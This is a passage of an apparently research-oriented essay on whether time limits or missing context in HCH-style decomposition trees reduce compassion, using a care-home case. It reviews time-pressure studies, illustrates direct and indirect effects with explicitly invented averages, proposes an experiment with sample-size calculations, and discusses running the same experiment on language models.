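The objection has some force for a high-bandwidth node, since raising its limit from 15 to 100 minutes would let it read everything. But a node limited to ten words reads them in under three seconds, and a whole day would give it no more facts. Ruth is missing from its input because of the word cap, which the designer chose for security.

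Even with high bandwidth, the time limit explains less of the narrowness than it seems to. Node B needs a little over three minutes to read its two pages of vacancies, and could read Ruth's one-page letter as well and still have ten minutes left. The 15-minute limit means somebody has to divide the file, but B could still be given the letter. To find out how much of the narrowness is due to time, one could ask the designer whether the questions would change if every node had twice as long.

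### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of time is the change in emotion when the time limit changes and the information stays the same. The indirect effect is the change caused by the narrower questions that a shorter time limit forces. Both can occur in the same scheme, and a designer who compares a full account under a long time limit with a fragment under a short one sees only the two effects combined.

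Suppose a researcher condenses the care-home case to one page that includes Ruth and Joan, and writes a second page of the same length that leaves them out. Four groups of people each read one of the pages, with either 30 minutes or 2 minutes to consider it, and rate their compassion from 0 to 10. These averages are invented:

| | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Fragment | 3.0 | 2.9 |

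Let F(t, c) be the average compassion with t minutes and text c. Then:

- Total loss = F(30, whole) − F(2, fragment) = 6.0 − 2.9 = 3.1
- Direct effect = F(30, whole) − F(2, whole) = 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2
- Indirect effect = F(2, whole) − F(2, fragment) = 5.8 − 2.9 = 2.9

So about 94 per cent of the loss comes from the change of text. Giving people 30 minutes with the fragment would raise compassion by only 0.1, while restoring the missing facts and keeping the two-minute limit would raise it by 2.9.

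The 2.9 counts as an effect of time only if the short time budget caused the fragment. If a security cap would have imposed the same fragment on a node with a whole day, the loss is an effect of the cap.

The split also depends slightly on the order of the steps. Taking the context away first lowers compassion by 3.0, and then shortening the time lowers it by another 0.1. The total drop is the same in either order, but shortening the time lowered compassion slightly more among people who knew about Ruth. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

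Here the interaction is tiny, but a large one would make the split meaningless. If the fragment with 30 minutes had averaged 5.9 and the other three averages had stayed the same, shortening the time first would lower the average by 0.2, and then removing the context would lower it by 2.9. In the reverse order, removing the context would lower it by 0.1 and shortening the time by 3.0. The order would determine which limit seemed responsible, even though people could cope with either one but not with both. A researcher therefore needs all four groups.

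### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In Ought's relay experiment of autumn 2018, a short time limit changed what people worked on. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes to work in a shared notes document and a code window, then left both to a new player. Together, the players worked for 48 hours, started 40 puzzles and solved four.

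Unlike a node in HCH, a relay player could read everything earlier players had written, but often didn't have time. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten minutes. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small job that could be done without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

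The players adapted to this by labeling their notes so that newcomers would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. This supports the objection about narrow questions, because the short shifts rewarded players for handing on pieces that made sense by themselves.

The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. One line of the code was wrong, and the mistake remained through the last player because ten minutes was too short to find it in such a complicated problem. C2's "friends" could remain in the same way if each reader took over the notes and nobody had time to look up which friends the letters meant.

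The relay cannot show what short shifts do to moral emotion. The puzzles involved nobody to feel sorry for, and Goldhaber and Evans didn't ask how players felt. The player who described the ten-page documents also mentioned feeling a lot of pressure, but that was pressure to catch up with the problem. No other group got the same notes and an hour to use them, so lack of time and lack of understanding always came together. The result on ability is uncertain too. Goldhaber said afterwards that the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software might explain why players solved so few puzzles.

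### Experiments that came close

No published study seems to have varied both time and context and measured moral emotion. The closest, *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!* (Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2022), varied both but measured selfishness. Students chose between 8 euros and 5 euros for themselves, and their choice also decided whether a second student got 2 euros or 5. Some saw question marks in place of the second student's money and could reveal the amounts with a free click, while others saw the amounts from the start. In each group, some had 8 seconds and the rest had no time limit.

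Hurried people clicked less often to see what the other student would get, and more of them took the 8 euros. When the screen showed everything, the time limit made no clear difference to their choices. The time limit therefore affected choices by leading people to skip information, and any direct effect was small. Unlike in the care-home case, participants skipped the information themselves.

In a follow-up, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse showed participants the other student's payoffs and hid their own. Hurried people skipped the hidden information too. They seem to have been avoiding a difficult decision rather than using the deadline as an excuse not to know, since nobody needs an excuse for finding out what they will earn. If nodes also avoid difficult decisions when they are short of time, a top node with permission to request Ruth's letter might not request it.

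Other experiments recorded what hurried people looked at. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, had 304 people accept or reject ways of dividing money with a partner. To see either person's amount, they had to uncover it with the mouse. Compared with a 10-second limit, a 3-second limit reduced the number of looks by 17 to 19 per cent, and a 1.5-second limit reduced it by about 37 per cent. People chose without uncovering either amount in 16 per cent of rounds with the 1.5-second limit, compared with 0.2 per cent with the 10-second limit.

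Choices also varied with which amount people uncovered first, mostly when they were hurried. Those who saw their partner's amount first chose more generously, and *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* found the same pattern. In both studies participants chose where to look, so those who looked at their partner's amount first may already have been more generous.

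Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, dealt with this by making people look at the other person's outcome instead of their own. This raised generosity, but only under time pressure. That interaction between time and information suggests a simple precaution. If C2 may have to hurry, somebody should put Ruth's letter where C2 will read it first.

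These were money games that lasted seconds, and the results are about what people chose. Zhang and Huang also crossed a time limit with a second factor, but that factor was whether a friend or a stranger needed help, not how much participants knew about the situation.

*Two Routes to the Perception of Need* (Dickert, 2008) measured feeling, but used a memory task instead of a deadline. 193 students read about either one or eight people with a life-threatening disease while remembering either two letters or ten. Their combined sympathy and worry, on a scale from 2 to 14, averaged 7.5 with ten letters and 6.8 with two, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone rehearsing ten letters is distracted but may have plenty of time, so this result provides little evidence about short time limits.

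Dickert excluded anyone who forgot the letters or did not follow the instructions, which removed 33 of the 114 students who had to remember ten letters but only 8 of the 79 who had to remember two. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in memory or effort as well as in load. Excluding everyone who missed a two-minute deadline would carry the same risk. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse instead fined late participants one euro and kept their choices.

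In *A Test of Dual-Process Reasoning in Charitable Giving*, Grossman, van der Weele and Andrijevik (2014) gave 224 people 10 euros each and invited them to donate some of it to victims of the war in Syria. Some participants saw photographs of victims, and each had to remember either a small or a large number. Neither the photographs nor the size of the number reliably changed the average gift. But when the researchers tested whether the large number made thinking harder, people remembering small and large numbers both solved an average of 1.6 out of four reasoning puzzles. The memory task may not have affected giving because it was too easy.

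### An experiment on the care-home case

A proper test needs a text that everyone can finish in the time allowed. If one group had two minutes with the 60-page file and another had 30 minutes, the first group would read fewer facts, so time and context would again change together. The experimenter can avoid this by using a 200-word digest, which an average reader finishes in 50 seconds and someone half as fast finishes in 100, both within the two-minute limit.

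The fragment should also be 200 words long, so that nobody has to read faster than anybody else. It replaces the sentences about Ruth and Joan with equally long ones about the building and the vacancies. Everyone answers the same question: how bad would the move be for the residents?

Seven groups would cover most of the suspects:

| Group | Time | Text | What participants hear about their role |
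|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 minutes | Whole case, particular wording | You alone advise the county. |
| Short time | 2 minutes | Whole case, particular wording | You alone advise the county. |
| Fragment | 30 minutes | Fragment, particular wording | You alone advise the county. |
| Short time and fragment | 2 minutes | Fragment, particular wording | You alone advise the county. |
| General wording | 30 minutes | Whole case, general wording | You alone advise the county. |
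| Shared role | 30 minutes | Whole case, particular wording | You are one of seven, and somebody else will decide. |
| Somebody waiting | 30 minutes | Whole case, particular wording | You alone advise the county, and a colleague is waiting for your answer. |

The first four groups combine each time condition with each context condition. Each of the other three changes one thing from the baseline. The general wording has to keep every fact, as in the four versions of the subquestion about Ruth and Joan. The waiting colleague adds time pressure without shortening the budget, much as the assistant hurried the seminary students.

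Thirty minutes is a long time to spend on 200 words, so many baseline participants would finish early. Teoh and Hutcherson's players took less than 4 seconds on average when given 10. The experimenter should record how long participants took but let them stop when they finish, because a node with a generous time budget may finish early too. This design tests the effect of a longer time budget. Testing the effect of 30 minutes of thought would require some way to keep people at the task, such as asking for a second draft.

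The experiment also doesn't test a whole day. Another group could read the digest in the morning and answer in the evening, and a further group could have three hours to read all 60 pages. No two-minute group would match this last one, but if it felt much more moral emotion than the baseline, the experimenter would know that the digest had left something out.

#### What to measure

The experimenter needs to measure what people feel, what they do about it and what they pass on. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* offers a model for the first two. About 1,180 participants rated their compassion for children in need on nine items, then said how much of an imaginary 25 dollars they would give. Before the donation question, they also reported whether they had expected a request for money, because people who expect one may hold back. A care-home version would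 also need items on anger and guilt, and a real bonus that participants could keep or give away.

Readers can check the content of what people pass on without knowing which group each answer came from. The experimenter could then give each answer to a new participant in the role of node C and measure their compassion. If C felt nothing after reading an answer from someone who had felt a great deal, the emotion was lost when the answer was passed up to C.

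Half of each group could rate their compassion before writing their answer and the other half afterwards, because rating it first may make the answer warmer, while rating it afterwards may miss a feeling that has faded. Participants should also rate the strongest feeling they had at any point, since those in the baseline group may have read about Joan 25 minutes earlier.

#### How to check that the conditions worked

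Zhang and Huang checked whether people felt hurried with an eight-item questionnaire that included "I feel that time is passing quickly". The same questionnaire would show whether the two-minute limit and the waiting colleague each made people feel hurried. If the two-minute group reported no hurry and no loss of compassion, the experiment would show that the short limit did not reduce compassion, but not whether time pressure does.

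The factual question used to distinguish general wording from missing context can also show whether the time limit affected context. If people in the two-minute group can't say that one resident depends on another to be understood, they did not finish reading or did not take it in, so the experimenter has changed their context as well as their time.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The number of people also depends on the size of the effect in standard deviations. If compassion ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.4 points on the 10-point scale. The totals, divided equally among the groups compared, are roughly these:

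| Aim | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a main effect of 0.2 | 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² | 784 |
| Detect an interaction of 0.2 | 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² | 3,136 |
| Show that time matters by less than 0.2 | 4 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² | 857 |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, here changing the time limit from two minutes to 30. Estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many people because it is a difference between two differences, each of which is uncertain.

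The sample size of 857 matters most for showing that the time limit has little or no effect. Failing to find a difference, as in the study of 53 students who rated their feelings after deciding in a hurry or at leisure, is weak evidence that there is none. To show that time matters by less than 0.2, the experimenter must rule out both losses and gains of 0.2 or more. The figure of 857 assumes that the true difference is zero, and the experiment would need more participants if there were a small real effect.

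In the invented averages, the number of people needed to detect an effect varies widely. The effect of context is nearly 1.5 standard deviations, so fewer than 20 people would probably be enough to detect it. The direct effect of time is 0.2 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and would take about 3,100 people to detect. The interaction is 0.1 points, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. It would take about 50,000 people to detect and would make no practical difference to anyone designing a tree.

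The experimenter should judge the effect of time mainly by comparing the two groups that read the whole case. People who read only the fragment may feel so little moral emotion that a shorter limit can't reduce it further. In that case, including them in the average would understate the effect of time. With 429 people in each of the seven groups, the experiment would need 3,003 people.

That plan compares five groups with the baseline, so there is roughly a one in five chance of at least one false positive. A threshold of 1 per cent for each comparison would lower this to about one in 20, but would require about 584 people per group, or 4,088 in all. That is large but not unusual. The test of psychological distance in 78 laboratories had nearly three times as many participants.

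### What the results would point to

Each pattern below is a comparison with the baseline group, and more than one could turn up at once.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Less compassion with short time, but not with somebody waiting | Too small a time budget | Give nodes longer. |
| Less compassion with short time and with somebody waiting, and both groups report hurry | Time pressure | Hide the countdown and don't mention that anyone is waiting. |
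| Less compassion with the fragment, at both time limits | Missing context | Tell nodes who would suffer, how, and who would cause it. |
| Less compassion only when short time and the fragment come together | An interaction | Fix whichever is cheaper. |
| Less compassion with general wording, although readers know the facts | Abstraction | Describe people and harms in particular terms. |
| Less guilt, or less compassion, in the shared role | Divided responsibility | Tell each node what depends on its answer, and let it object. |
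| As much compassion as the baseline, but answers that leave it out | Unreported emotion | Ask nodes what troubled them most. |

The second row is less certain than the others. If both groups felt less, hurry is the simplest explanation, but two minutes could also be too short. A group with two minutes and no visible clock would help separate the two explanations.

Testing the fragment would also not show how much context to restore. Every added fact increases the security risk, so the experimenter could follow up with a series of fragments, each one sentence longer than the last. If the ten-word sentence about Joan restored most of the lost compassion, a designer would have little reason to risk sending the rest of the letter.

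The table doesn't include distance because everyone in the experiment reads text about strangers. Testing its effect would require another group to watch a recording of Ruth and Joan at breakfast, with commentary that gives the same facts.

### Running the experiment on language models

Running the experiment with language models would be cheaper and would make it easier to vary time and context separately. The time limit would be replaced by a limit on reasoning, which is the text a model writes to itself before it answers. The model processes its input before this reasoning starts, so the experimenter could give it the full 24,000-word file under even the tightest limit. People working under a tight time limit would need a digest instead.

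The experimenter could also clear the model's memory between runs, so that the same model judges the whole case and then judges the fragment without remembering Ruth, which no human participant can do.

However, running one model 857 times is closer to asking one person 857 times than to asking 857 people. The runs would show precisely how that model behaves, but not whether other models behave the same way. The experimenter would need to test several models and many cases besides the care home.

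The ratings would also be harder to interpret. A compassion rating of 6 out of 10 may describe what a decent person would feel on reading the letter. The model's recommendations and what it passes on are safer measures, because the rest of the tree depends on them whether or not the model feels anything.

A reasoning limit is also a poor simulation of a human deadline. A person with two minutes may feel tense, skim the page and miss Joan, whereas a model with a tight limit still processes the whole page but has less chance to reason about it. The model's first response may already reflect the writing of many people who had plenty of time to be moved, so a short limit might reduce the compassion in its response only slightly but reduce a person's a lot. The limit could instead affect the model more, if it needed to reason to infer that Joan would lose her interpreter and a human reader saw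 this at once. A model told that its limit is tight might also write more curtly just because hurried people do, so some runs should impose the limit without mentioning it.

If people write the records that a model learns from, the designer needs the human version of the experiment. If models answer the subquestions from the start, the designer should test those models with the same limits and fragments they will get in use.
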